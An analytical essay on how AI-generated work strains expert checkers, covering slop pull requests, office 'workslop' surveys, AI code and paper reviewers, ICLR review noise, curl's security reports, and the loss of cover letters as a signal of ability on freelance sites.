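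The study had no comparison group because AI tools reached every project at about the same time. Its estimate would therefore include the effect of anything else that changed in 2025, such as a weak job market that led people to build up their profiles. Reassuringly, the researchers found no effect on pull requests when they ran the same test with a false start date of January 2024.

They also interviewed 11 maintainers and surveyed 229 people who work on open-source software about possible remedies. The most popular was stricter automated testing before anyone looks at a submission, which 73% said they were likely to adopt. Only 34% said they were likely to recruit more people to sort submissions, the one remedy that directly adds human checkers. One practitioner wrote that rejecting submissions "takes more time than just writing the code".

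Checking may take much less time when the problem is obvious. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled as "slop", or low-quality AI output, and found 1,786. Maintainers accepted fewer than 1% of them. The typical one added 33 lines, received one comment, and was closed within about six hours. That is elapsed time, not working time, but a maintainer who writes at most one comment probably hasn't spent long on the request.

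Maintainers said that 122 submissions made no sense, 92 had no point and 64 didn't fix the problem. They said another 141 broke the project's rules on AI, and 117 simply looked AI-generated. They gave no reason in 439 cases, mostly in two projects that account for about 42% of the sample. Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any submissions with such a label, but this is a minimum, since many maintainers reject poor work without labelling it.

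Other researchers classified rejected submissions from coding agents, whether or not anyone had called them slop. Of the 353 in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), about 36% had a visible technical failure, such as a failed test, and 31% failed for process reasons, such as somebody else having already made the change. The reason for the other 33% was unclear. Of the 600 in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), only 22% had a problem with the code itself, and 38% never got a meaningful human review. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear reviewer feedback in 68% of its sample.

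So the rejection rate is a poor measure of how often AI writes bad code. A correct change can be rejected because nobody wanted it or because it was too long to read. One maintainer wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". The 38% that nobody properly reviewed also suggest that when there is more work than experts have time to check, as happens after the last row of the table above, some of it sits unreviewed.

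METR (2026) avoided some of these problems by paying four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without telling them who had written the changes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the projects' automated tests, some for poor style and others because they didn't fix the problem or broke something else. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get feedback and try again. Newer models would probably do better.

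The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing the AI's approval rate by the human one, so an AI model with 34% approval would score 50%. If experts reject about a third of the work that other experts have already accepted, some of what looks like poor AI work is disagreement between checkers. That disagreement also makes it hard for a novice to learn from a rejection what would have been good enough.

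### Workslop in offices

Offices keep no public record of who rejected what, so the evidence on office work comes mostly from surveys. In September 2025, Stanford's Social Media Lab and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, popularised the word "workslop". According to Fortune (2025), the researchers use it for AI-generated content that looks like good work but lacks the substance to move a task forward.

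In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, a survey of full-time American desk workers, 40% of respondents believed they had received workslop in the past month. They estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received, and reported spending an average of an hour and 51 minutes dealing with each case. Managers were more likely to report it than other staff (54% against 38.5%), and 53% of respondents admitted that some of the work they sent might be workslop.

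BetterUp estimates from these answers that workslop costs $186 a month per employee, or more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 workers. The annual total works only if the $186 applies just to the 40% who reported workslop, which gives about $8.9 million. Applied to all 10,000 workers, it would be about $22 million.

The estimates rest on what recipients remember and believe. A recipient often can't tell whether a colleague used AI, and may blame it for any polished but useless report. People also remember the annoying cases best. The survey has no figure for how much time workers spent on colleagues' bad work before 2022, so we can't tell how much of the burden is new. It also compares managers with other staff, not experts with novices, so we can't tell whether specialists bear most of the cost.

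BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the answer. *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* offers the company's own platform as the solution and invites readers to send in their workslop stories, which is likely to attract people who have one. It gives the sample as 1,150 people, while the text of the other page gives 1,004. The figures may still be correct, but they aren't reliable enough to use in a budget.

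Later surveys have similar weaknesses. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,100 Americans who use AI at work, run by Zapier, which sells automation software. 58% said they spent at least three hours a week revising or redoing AI output, yet 92% said AI made them more productive. Both can be true if AI saves them more time than they spend on corrections. The question also seems to cover people's own AI output, so the 58% figure is weak evidence of how much extra work AI creates for colleagues.

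*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) is more useful for understanding the complaint than for measuring it. In it, 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to the recipient. One objected to polished drafts whose confident tone hides that nobody has checked the details. Another disliked emails with a note asking the reader to verify the AI's content, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME". Such a note is an honest warning, but without showing where to look, it leaves the reader to check everything.

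A firm could measure the burden on reviewers much better by timing them as they check a random mix of work that juniors did with and without AI. It would also need to plant some errors and count how many the reviewers catch, because checking faster is not a saving if they miss more.

### Can AI do the checking?

If AI makes work easier to produce, it might also make it easier to check. In some fields it already has. With the old ciphers, for example, a program can test whether a key produces readable text. Catalini and colleagues call this easy verification and include mathematical proofs among their examples. In other fields, they warn, an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI that did the work.

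Suppose that 20% of AI drafts contain an error and an AI checker catches 80% of errors in tests. If that rate holds for these drafts, 4% still have an error after checking. But if the checker has learned from similar data and also treats thirty days' notice as normal, it may catch only 40% of the errors. Then 12% of drafts still have an error, while the firm believes the figure is 4%. Using a different company's model as the checker might help. Giving the checker information that the first model lacked, such as how long the furniture maker needs to find another supplier, would also help, but somebody has to know that this information matters.

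The best evidence on AI review in practice comes from the same Tilburg University group that studied Copilot. In February 2025, GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, which reads a pull request and comments on possible bugs and improvements. A human maintainer still decides whether to accept the pull request. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compares 689 maintainers who began using the tool with 1,902 who didn't, across 3,937 Python projects and almost a million pull requests.

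Human submissions that the AI reviewed were merged somewhat faster. At any given moment, an open one was about 4% more likely to be merged than one without AI review. For submissions of average size, human or not, the advantage was about 16%, and it shrank by roughly 2% with each doubling of added lines, so even quite long submissions were merged a little faster.

But after adopting the AI reviewer, the maintainers also handled about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more review comments on each. Faster feedback may have encouraged people to submit more. If the same thing happened to the expert with ten juniors, having 10% more items to check would almost cancel out the time saved by a 10% shorter check on each (0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99).

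Submissions from automated accounts, or bots, also increased, but here the ones with an AI review were about 21% less likely to be merged at any given moment. Most of these bots follow fixed rules, such as proposing an update whenever a new version of a package comes out. Only 13 of the 119 bots were AI agents, and they produced 1.7% of all pull requests, so the result is not mainly about AI agents.

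Maintainers also chose whether to adopt the tool. If they adopted it because their projects were getting busier, the extra submissions may have caused the adoption instead of the other way round. The study measured how quickly maintainers accepted changes, not whether the changes were good, and a maintainer who trusts the AI's comments and reads less carefully would also be faster.

People who run open-source projects are divided about AI reviewers. In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, 48% said they were likely to use them as a first filter. This seems reasonable. If the AI rejects the submissions that plainly don't work, experts can spend their time on the rest, although those are also the hardest to check.

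### Will the load last?

Some of the load may be temporary. When a firm first adopts AI, experts have to write guidelines, correct the same mistakes repeatedly, and learn where the model tends to go wrong. In the example with ten juniors, suppose the expert spends 60 hours on a checklist and automated tests, and this cuts each check from 72 minutes to 50. At 25.2 items a week, the expert saves a little over nine hours weekly and recovers the 60 hours in less than seven weeks.

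The AI-reviewer study offers some support for this. Human submissions jumped in the first month, then returned to their old level and eventually fell below the comparison group's. They also became smaller, with about 14% fewer lines added and 34% fewer files changed, which should make them easier to check. Contributors may have learned to send work that reviewers could handle, or some may have lost interest.

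Other evidence suggests that the extra work of checking is lasting. In the earlier Copilot study, rework did not clearly rise in the first five months, but it was 4% to 10% higher in every month after that, perhaps because more people had started using the tool. If this were a temporary adjustment, the extra rework should have faded. Maintainers labelled 13 pull requests as slop in September 2025 and 342 in May 2026, and the number stayed at about that level in June and July. Part of the rise may be because the word became popular, and three months is a short time to judge whether the number will fall.

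Whether the checking load lasts probably depends on which checks a firm can remove. It can automate a test for a missing clause once and use it on every later contract, but specialists have to repeat the checks that rely on tacit knowledge for every new client.

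## Journals, courts and projects that take work from anyone

A law firm can ask its juniors for fewer drafts, make them test their own work before a senior lawyer checks it, or bill the client for the extra hours. Journals, courts and open-source projects have much less control over how much they have to check, because most of the people who send them work are strangers. These people don't pay for the reader's time, and many never come back to learn what was wrong.

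Journals, courts and projects that take work from anyone have long relied on the effort of producing a submission to limit how many they receive. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that this effort served science as a rough filter, and that AI weakens the filter by making plausible papers easy to produce while they remain hard to verify.

Suppose a software project pays $500 for each real security flaw reported, and 5% of an unskilled person's reports are correct. Each report then earns the sender $25 on average. If a plausible report takes ten hours to write, the sender earns $2.50 an hour, and few people will bother. If an AI model writes it in five minutes, the sender earns $300 an hour. For every correct report, 19 are wrong, and if each wrong one takes two hours to refute, the project's volunteers, not the senders, spend 38 hours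 on them.

### Research conferences

Computer science conferences select papers through peer review, as journals do. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker analysed five years of ratings from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. By early November 2026, papers submitted for the 2027 conference had received 125,048 first-round reviews. Assuming three hours each, they represent about 188 years of full-time work.

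| ICLR year | Papers reviewed | Accepted papers that belong in the top 32% | Top-tenth papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 67.5% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 65.7% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 64.8% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 63.9% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 58.5% | 25% |

The last two columns come from simulations. Nobody can observe a paper's true quality, so Arbuzov and colleagues define it as whatever its reviewers' opinions have in common. They measure noise as the variance among reviews of the same paper divided by the variance in quality among papers. The correlation between two reviews of one paper is 1 / (1 + noise). Noise rose from 2.73 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027, so the correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.19.

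Reviewers' disagreement about the same paper did not increase between 2023 and 2025, which suggests that overwork had not made them less consistent. Instead, the papers had become harder to tell apart. Clear accepts fell from 12.0% of ratings to 7.8%, while the share of low ratings stayed near a third. ICLR was therefore receiving many more papers close to the acceptance line, where reviewers' differences of opinion matter most, rather than mainly more poor ones.

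The share of accepted papers that belonged fell suddenly in 2027, by 5.4 points, and extra noise explains only 0.7 points of that. The rest came from how the conference coped, with about three reviews per paper instead of about four and a rating scale with four levels instead of six. Restoring the old number of reviews would take about fifty more working years of reviewing and recover less than half of the loss. At a noise of 4.21, the average scores of two separate panels of three reviewers would have a correlation of 3 / (3 + 4.21), or 0.42, and with four reviewers on each panel it would be only 0.49.

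Other conferences have grown quickly too. AAAI, a general AI conference, received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). It recruited over 28,000 people to handle them, nearly three times as many as for 2025. Conferences find it harder to add senior people. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) shows that between 2024 and 2025 ICLR's submissions rose by 60% and its list of reviewers doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and recommend decisions, rose by only about a third.

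It isn't clear how much of this growth AI caused. The best evidence on researchers' output is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before review) from 2018 to June 2024. The researchers identified AI-assisted abstracts with a detection program much like the one Daniotti and colleagues used for code, trained on abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. They counted each author as an AI user from the first paper the program flagged, and compared users with similar non-users. After adopting AI, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% more on the biology site bioRxiv, and 60% more on the social-science site SSRN.

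These figures may overstate the effect. An author who has a productive year posts more papers, so the program has more chances to flag one, and the extra papers are then attributed to AI. The figures also can't explain ICLR's growth by themselves. If every author wrote 60% more papers, submissions would be 1.6 times as high, but ICLR's rose about eightfold. Kusumegi and colleagues excluded core AI research and studied older models, so AI's effect at ICLR could be larger, but the field probably also gained many new authors.

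Some of the extra papers are presumably good work that the effort of writing in English had held back. Output rose by 43% to 89%, depending on the site, among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 24% to 46% among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. However, AI-assisted papers with more complex prose were less likely to be published, the reverse of the pattern in other papers. Reviewers can no longer use the writing to judge quickly which papers deserve their time.

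The crudest failures are easy to catch. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 ICLR 2027 submissions and 10 arXiv papers with unfinished results, some with notes marking the numbers as placeholders. Shah does not claim to know whether AI wrote them or whether their authors meant to deceive. The 20 submissions are about one in 2,000 of those ICLR reviewed. A program can search for the telltale phrases, but an expert needs hours to check a competent-looking paper with a flawed experiment.

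### Security reports went from false to numerous

The software project curl has received both junk and a glut of sound work within a single year. curl transfers data over the internet, and manufacturers build it into phones, cars and televisions. For six years the project paid people who found security flaws in its software. Afroz and colleagues recount that AI-written reports cut the share of valid reports from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty, and that curl ended the payments in January 2026.

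The number of reports fell at first, although Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, noted that some junk was still arriving (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*). The number then rose again, even though there were no payments for reports. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarises one of Stenberg's posts, the volume had doubled again after March, nearly every report showed signs of AI, and the share the team confirmed was back at 15% to 16%. By the middle of the year curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024.

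AI-assisted reports have become good as well as numerous, and that makes more work for the teams that receive them. Suppose that refuting a false report takes one hour and dealing with a real flaw takes ten, because somebody has to write a fix, find out which versions are affected and publish a warning. If a team receives 100 reports and 5% are real, it needs 95 + 50 = 145 hours. If it receives 200 and 15% are real, it needs 170 + 300 = 470 hours. The workload roughly triples, but the team fixes 30 flaws instead of 5.

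The October release of curl fixed 22 vulnerabilities, Stenberg announced, up from nine in the previous release. One was a serious flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. A researcher at Anthropic found it with the company's scanning tool. Maintainers still have to judge much of what the tool reports. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team's assessment of 45 of the tool's findings, classed only five as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining one had the facts backwards, and following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about.

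A project can reduce junk reports by making them unprofitable or filtering them out. But filtering out correct reports leaves the flaws in place, so the only real remedy is more people or tools to fix the flaws.

### Courts and a gaming hobby

Courts have even less control over how many lawsuits they receive, since a judge can't dismiss one for lack of time. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Invented decisions are easy to catch because anyone can search for them in a legal database. Checking whether a real decision supports the argument that cites it takes much longer.

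People without lawyers are likely to add more work for courts than careless lawyers do. Suppose the mill ends the timber contract and the furniture maker sues without a lawyer. The furniture maker can use AI to produce thirty pages of argument in an afternoon. The judge has to read them, and the mill has to pay its lawyers to answer every claim. Some claims will be hopeless, but others will be valid ones that the person could never have afforded to bring before. A court that discouraged both would save time but also deter people with good cases.

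The video-game site decomp.dev could not cope with the work it received, even though that work was relatively easy to check. Decompiling a game means reconstructing its source code from the finished program. Volunteers usually aim for code that compiles into exactly the original program, so a computer can test each piece. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that a moderately sized game used to take several people years, but models such as GPT-6 Astra have made the work far quicker.

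In October 2026, decomp.dev, a site that tracks volunteer projects to decompile games, removed its public index and stopped accepting new projects, though it still tracks existing ones (Kicevski, 2026, *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*). Its creator, Luke Street, complained mostly about people who copied half-finished projects and completed them with AI, without contributing much to the original. Others rushed out barely working versions for modern computers while volunteers were still decompiling the game.

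Street doesn't object to careful use of AI and says it can speed up the work significantly. But an automatic test can't show who did the original work, whether a team had ruled out AI for legal reasons, or whether a contributor understands the code. Street said one hobbyist could not enforce such standards across hundreds of projects. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) also quotes Street as saying that the communities had always intended decompilation mainly as research into how the games work. A port that nobody understands adds little to that research, even if it runs perfectly.

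### What each defence costs

An institution can stop accepting outside work, as curl did with security reports in July 2026. Stenberg writes that the maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to work they had neglected, and that no customers objected. But the flaws remained in the software, and an attacker with the same AI tools could have looked for them that month. Some of the 22 fixes in October may have been for flaws that would otherwise have been reported in July. Afroz and colleagues warn that open-source projects also recruit future maintainers from among strangers, so a project that permanently excludes them may eventually run short of maintainers.

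A milder version is to admit only people whom existing members know or trust. Jazzband, a group that maintained Python packages, instead let everyone who joined change the code directly. According to its closure announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), AI-generated submissions made this arrangement "untenable". Vouching would have kept out most of these submissions, but also competent newcomers who knew nobody in the group, the people AI was supposed to help.

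Fees can make people lose money by sending bad work. Suppose the project that pays $500 for a flaw also asks for a $30 deposit, which it returns if the report is right. Someone who is right 5% of the time now loses $3.50 per report on average (0.05 × 500 − 0.95 × 30). An expert who is right half the time still makes $235. A beginner who is right 10% of the time makes $23 instead of $50, and a volunteer who wants no reward risks the deposit without gaining any money. Fees therefore work best where people submit work for money.

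For 2027, ICLR limited each author to twenty submissions, only one of which could lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. This is a sensible way to make authors review in return for submitting, but it can't create experts. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) notes that about a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no such reviewer, and that one qualified author can cover several papers. New researchers are the least likely to have a qualified co-author, so the rule restricts them most. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began requiring survey articles, which summarise existing research, to pass peer review before it posts them. That reduces the load on its moderators by sending the articles to conferences and journals that are already short of reviewers.

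Penalties depend on knowing who the sender is. The curl project asked people reporting bugs to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it, according to the Linux news site LWN. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat. Lawyers can lose their licences, so court fines and bar complaints should deter them more than penalties deter anonymous bug hunters or people who represent themselves in court once in their life.

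Machine-checkable proof is the best defence where it applies. In mathematics, an author can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An expert still has to confirm that the theorem says what the author claims, but doesn't have to follow the proof. A security reporter can supply a script that triggers the reported flaw. The script shows that the behaviour is real but not that it is a security problem, as with the 36 ordinary bugs in curl.

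Most research can't offer even that much. Ma proposes that authors submit a "blueprint" with each paper, linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions so that a reviewer can check one link at a time. Authors would do this work once, and every later reader would benefit. I think this is promising for honest authors, who often know more about the weak points of their argument than they put in the paper. But it would be a poor filter, because an AI model can produce a convincing blueprint as easily as a convincing paper.

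### AI as the first reader

AI can also read everything first and pass the most promising items to experts. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, calculates how much this could help. Experts have time to check B items out of a pool of K, and a share p of the pool is worth their time. J measures how much the cheap first reading reveals about which items those are, in bits of information. The share of worthwhile items among those the experts check can be at most about

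p + 0.59 × √(J × K / B)

Suppose experts can check 100 of 2,000 items, of which 5% are worthwhile. If they choose at random, they find 5. With a weak first reader that supplies 0.01 bits per item, the formula shows that they can find at most 31. A simple yes-or-no filter that passes 43% of worthwhile items and 19% of the rest also supplies about 0.01 bits, but experts who check 100 of the items it passes would find only about 11. To get much closer to 31, the first reader has to pick out a few items with great confidence. Still, even the simple filter doubles the number of worthwhile items experts find, so it is worth using, provided that somebody accepts that it rejects more than half of the worthwhile items.

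For its 2026 meeting, AAAI became the first major conference to give every live submission an official AI review. Reviewers elsewhere have used AI without being told to. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews at one major AI conference. Ma also cites tests in which AI systems missed far too many significant errors in scientific manuscripts to serve as a filter, although newer models may do better.

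*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that ICML, another large machine-learning conference, ran in 2026 to compare two policies on how reviewers could use AI. The conference had 24,661 submissions. Average scores under the two policies differed by just 0.002 points, according to Voss (2026), in *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails*. This might mean that AI makes little difference to reviews, or that reviewers ignored the rules. The averages also don't show whether AI users agreed more with one another, since two groups can have the same average but different spreads.

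ICLR has instead offered AI feedback to authors. In September 2026 it gave them a week's access to a Google tool that comments on drafts before submission, and it did not share the comments with reviewers. ICLR (2026) reports that in an earlier trial at ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. This figure is self-reported, and satisfied users may be more likely to respond. Still, authors can fix gaps more easily than anyone else, and reviewers then never have to see them.

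### Whether judgment becomes uniform

Reviewers of the same paper disagree a great deal, but if their errors are independent, averaging several reviews cancels out some of those errors. Copies of one AI model would share many errors, so a panel of them would look more reliable than it was.

Suppose an AI reviewer is as noisy as a human ICLR reviewer, but 60% of its error variance on a paper comes from errors it repeats every time. Averaging three people's scores reduces the error variance from 4.21 to 1.40, while averaging the scores of three copies of the model reduces it only to 3.09 (0.6 × 4.21 + 0.4 × 4.21 / 3). The copies' scores would have a correlation of about 0.68 with each other, compared with 0.19 for the people's, but their average would be less correlated with the paper's quality (0.49, compared with 0.65). The conference would therefore accept worse papers, even though its reviewers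 agreed much more.

An AI reader much better than a person would reverse this. If its total noise were below about 1.9, three copies would beat three people even with the shared errors. A model may well reach that level for checking mathematics or code. Judging whether an unusual idea is important may take longer, and the copies' shared taste would also do the most damage there.

When a current model scores the same paper repeatedly, its scores agree more than those of different human reviewers do. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss 2026) reports a University of Auckland study in which GPT-6 Sol scored ICLR papers ten times each and gave 56.5% of them the same score every time. Voss treats this as a sign of inconsistency. But at ICLR 2020, which had four rating levels and about three reviewers per paper, only about a quarter of papers got the same score from all their reviewers, and in other years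 5% to 13% did. Different models would probably disagree more than copies of one model do, so a conference that wanted AI reviews could at least use several models.

There is some evidence that human reviewers can agree more without becoming more accurate. ICLR reviewers revise their scores after authors reply to criticism, and in 2025 the correlation between reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated such revisions without any new information about the papers, the correlation still rose to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that deserved selection fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The simulation shows only that reviewers can converge without learning anything, and the real revisions may have improved the selection because real replies contain information.

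Authors will also adapt to an AI reader. Anyone who can run the same model can revise a paper until the model rates it highly, which may improve the paper or only fit it to the model's preferences. Similarly, in an experiment Doshi and Hauser published in 2024, short stories whose writers had received ideas from GPT-4 were rated higher individually but resembled one another more than stories written without AI. If AI both helps write papers and selects them, the same preferences affect both steps.

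The effect would be worst for good papers that a model rates poorly. In the 2027 simulation, a paper in the top tenth has a one in four chance of rejection. If it goes to three conferences with independent reviewers and the same odds, all three will reject it less than 2% of the time. If all three rely on the same model, and the first rejection came from a consistent bias in that model, the other two would reject it as well.

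A conference could estimate how many good papers its AI was rejecting by sending a random sample of its rejections to human reviewers, without telling them which papers the AI had rejected. Giving 200 such papers three reviews each would take about 1,800 hours at Arbuzov and colleagues' rate of three hours per review. That is less than one working year, while the first round of ICLR 2027 took 188.

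## When polished work stops showing who is able

Effort limited how much work people sent in and helped readers judge the sender. A client who received a clear, well-organised contract could assume that its author knew the law, because people who didn't could rarely write one. Polish was a quality signal, a visible feature of work that others use to judge the ability or effort behind it. AI now lets nearly everyone produce polished work, so employers and managers need other ways to tell who is able.

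### Why a signal has to cost something

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained that a signal can sort people by ability, even if it produces nothing useful, as long as able people can acquire it more easily than others.

Suppose an employer pays able workers 2 more than weak ones but can't tell them apart before hiring. A strong application, with a well-researched letter and a neat sample of work, takes time and effort worth 1 to an able person and 3 to a weak one. An able person gains 1 by sending it (2 − 1), while a weak person would lose 1 (2 − 3). Only able people send strong applications, so the employer can treat a strong application as a sign of ability.

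Suppose a weak worker is worth 10 and an able one 12, and AI cuts the cost of a strong application to 0.2 for both. Either would gain 1.8 by submitting one, so everyone does, and the employer can only pay applicants their average worth. If half the applicants are able, everyone is paid 11 and keeps 10.8. Before AI, the able kept 11 and the weak 10, so the able lose 0.2 and the weak gain 0.8. If only one applicant in ten is able, pay falls to 10.2, so the able lose 1 and the weak gain nothing.

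When there are equal numbers of able and weak applicants, people are 0.3 better off on average because they waste less effort on applications. The harm comes when an employer can't avoid hiring a weak worker for a job that a weak worker can't do.

Strong applications no longer show who is able here because their cost has fallen below the premium of 2 for both able and weak applicants. If AI cut the cost to 0.2 for the able but only to 2.5 for the weak, strong applications would sort people as well as before. That could happen if a good application still required knowing what to ask the model for. The economist Bo Cowgill argues on Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can weaken signals of skill under some conditions and strengthen them under others.

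### Cover letters on a freelance site

The best evidence on what happened in practice comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers send a written proposal with a price. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. Galdin told the Tuck School of Business that employers on the site get around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable.

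An AI model scored the letters from 0 to 18. Most of the score depended on whether the letter responded to the particular job, for example by showing that the writer understood its goal. Letters copied almost word for word from a worker's earlier application got no credit for tailoring.

Before ChatGPT, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a letter one standard deviation (SD) better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. By the spring and summer of 2024, it was worth only $14.85, 42% less. Over the same period, the value of a one-SD better reputation score rose from $27.96 to $46.24. The site calculates that score mostly from past work.

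The letters had been informative because they reflected effort. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters, even when comparing applications by the same person. Among those hired, people with more tailored letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average application took only about a minute and a half, so AI did not have to save much time to make the letters less informative.

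In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes proposals. Letters from this tool scored 11.9 on average, against 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT, and the ones workers spent longer on scored lower. Across all the letters from 2024, a good score no longer predicted a five-star job. The time a worker spent on the letter still did, but employers can't see it. Scores varied more than before, but employers paid a smaller premium for a higher score.

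These are all observed results, but they come from comparing two periods, and other things also changed between them. Applications per job, for example, rose from 29 to 63.

Galdin and Silbert's best-known figures come from a simulation of whom employers would have hired if letters had carried no information. The simulation used estimates, based on data from before ChatGPT, of each applicant's ability and the cost to them of doing the job. In it, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average pay fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off, because lower pay offset the loss from hiring weaker workers.

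Able workers lose so much in the simulation because they tend to have higher costs and can't win by cutting their prices. They can't rely on their public profiles either, because details such as country and reputation explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

The simulation describes an extreme case, since tailoring was still worth $14.85 in 2024. It also leaves out any effect of AI on the work itself. If AI helps weaker programmers write better code, employers lose less by hiring them than the simulation implies.

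Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site and found that access to the AI tool brought workers more replies from employers and improved the weakest writers' letters most. They agree that letters lost value as a signal, but found no evidence of a change in overall hiring rates or wages. This is consistent with the simulated drop in hiring of able workers, because total hiring can stay the same while different people get the jobs, but it casts some doubt on the simulated fall in pay.

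AI may also help weak applicants less than they expect. *Labor market signals*, a paper accepted by the Journal of Labor Economics in 2026, finds that AI improved the letters of weak applicants most but did not get them more interviews, because the improvement came in standard passages that recruiters care little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

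### Skill signals lose weight and price gains it

Cover letters are easy to fake with AI, but degrees and work histories are much harder. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied both kinds of information on Upwork, a larger freelance site, by following 49,610 freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

For each quarter, they trained a model to predict how many contracts a worker would win, using four kinds of information: self-description, education and past jobs, reputation on the site, and hourly rate. They then measured how much each kind contributed to the prediction. Suppose there are only two kinds, profile and hourly rate. Given neither, the model predicts that a translator will win 2 contracts. It predicts 3 from the profile alone, 2.5 from the rate alone and 4 from both. The profile adds 1 contract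 if it is included first and 1.5 if it is included after the rate, so its contribution is the average, 1.25. The rate's contribution, calculated the same way, is 0.75, and together they account for the 2 extra contracts.

Siddiq and Zhang compared the work most exposed to AI, such as translation, with work that AI barely touches. After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of the three skill signals fell by 7.8% in the most exposed work relative to the unexposed work, while price's contribution rose by 1.1%. In the last year of the data, these changes were larger, at 10.1% and 1.8%.

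These percentages are only indirect evidence of how clients choose. The contributions add up to predicted demand, and the number of contracts in the most exposed work fell by about 7%, so some contributions had to fall, as Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge. A profile, unlike an hourly rate, also shows that someone is a translator, so a slump in translation could lower the profile's contribution even if clients still chose among translators exactly as before.

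Comparing stronger and weaker workers gives more convincing evidence. Workers with strong profiles won more contracts than those with weak ones, but in the most exposed work this lead shrank by 6.2% more than in unexposed work, and by 10.3% more in the last year. Demand also shifted towards cheaper workers. The shift over the whole period could be chance, but the 7.9% shift in the last year was clear. Siddiq and Zhang could see only profiles that still existed in March 2026, so they missed anyone who had given up and closed their account.

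They interpret the results as commoditisation, meaning clients treat workers as interchangeable and choose on price. In the earlier example, suppose AI improves weak workers' output so much that an able worker is worth only 0.5 more. An able applicant would no longer spend 1 on a strong application, and the employer wouldn't miss it. By contrast, an employer who has lost a signal still wants the able worker and would pay for a better test.

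The two freelance studies disagree about reputation. It became more valuable on Freelancer.com, as expected if employers were looking for a substitute for cover letters. On Upwork it counted for less, as did education and past jobs, which suggests that clients cared less about skill. One study covers coding up to mid-2024 and the other covers all trades up to 2026, so both explanations may be right in different places. A shift towards cheaper workers fits either explanation, because employers who can't tell who is able also choose by price.

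### Inside the firm

Managers also have trouble judging the people they already employ, because a polished draft no longer shows where its author struggled. If two junior lawyers hand in equally good supply contracts, one may be able to explain the notice period while the other simply accepted the model's suggestion. The senior lawyer can't tell from the drafts which of them to send to negotiate alone.

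Juniors may also hide what they don't know. *The Fabricated Front* (van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analyses 1,250 interviews about AI at work, which Anthropic conducted using an AI interviewer. In one, a medical student described asking an AI tool questions "I'm too nervous to ask in real life" and using it to check a diagnosis and treatment plan before presenting them to the senior doctor. The student probably presents better plans as a result, but the senior doctor, whose job includes noticing and correcting a student's uncertainty, no longer sees it.

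Hiding uncertainty came up in about 30% of the interviews, and in 93% of those cases people created or allowed the concealment. The 93% is weaker evidence than it sounds because an AI model classified the interviews, and only about 40 people, 11% of these cases, raised the issue explicitly. In the rest, the model judged that what people described could hide uncertainty.

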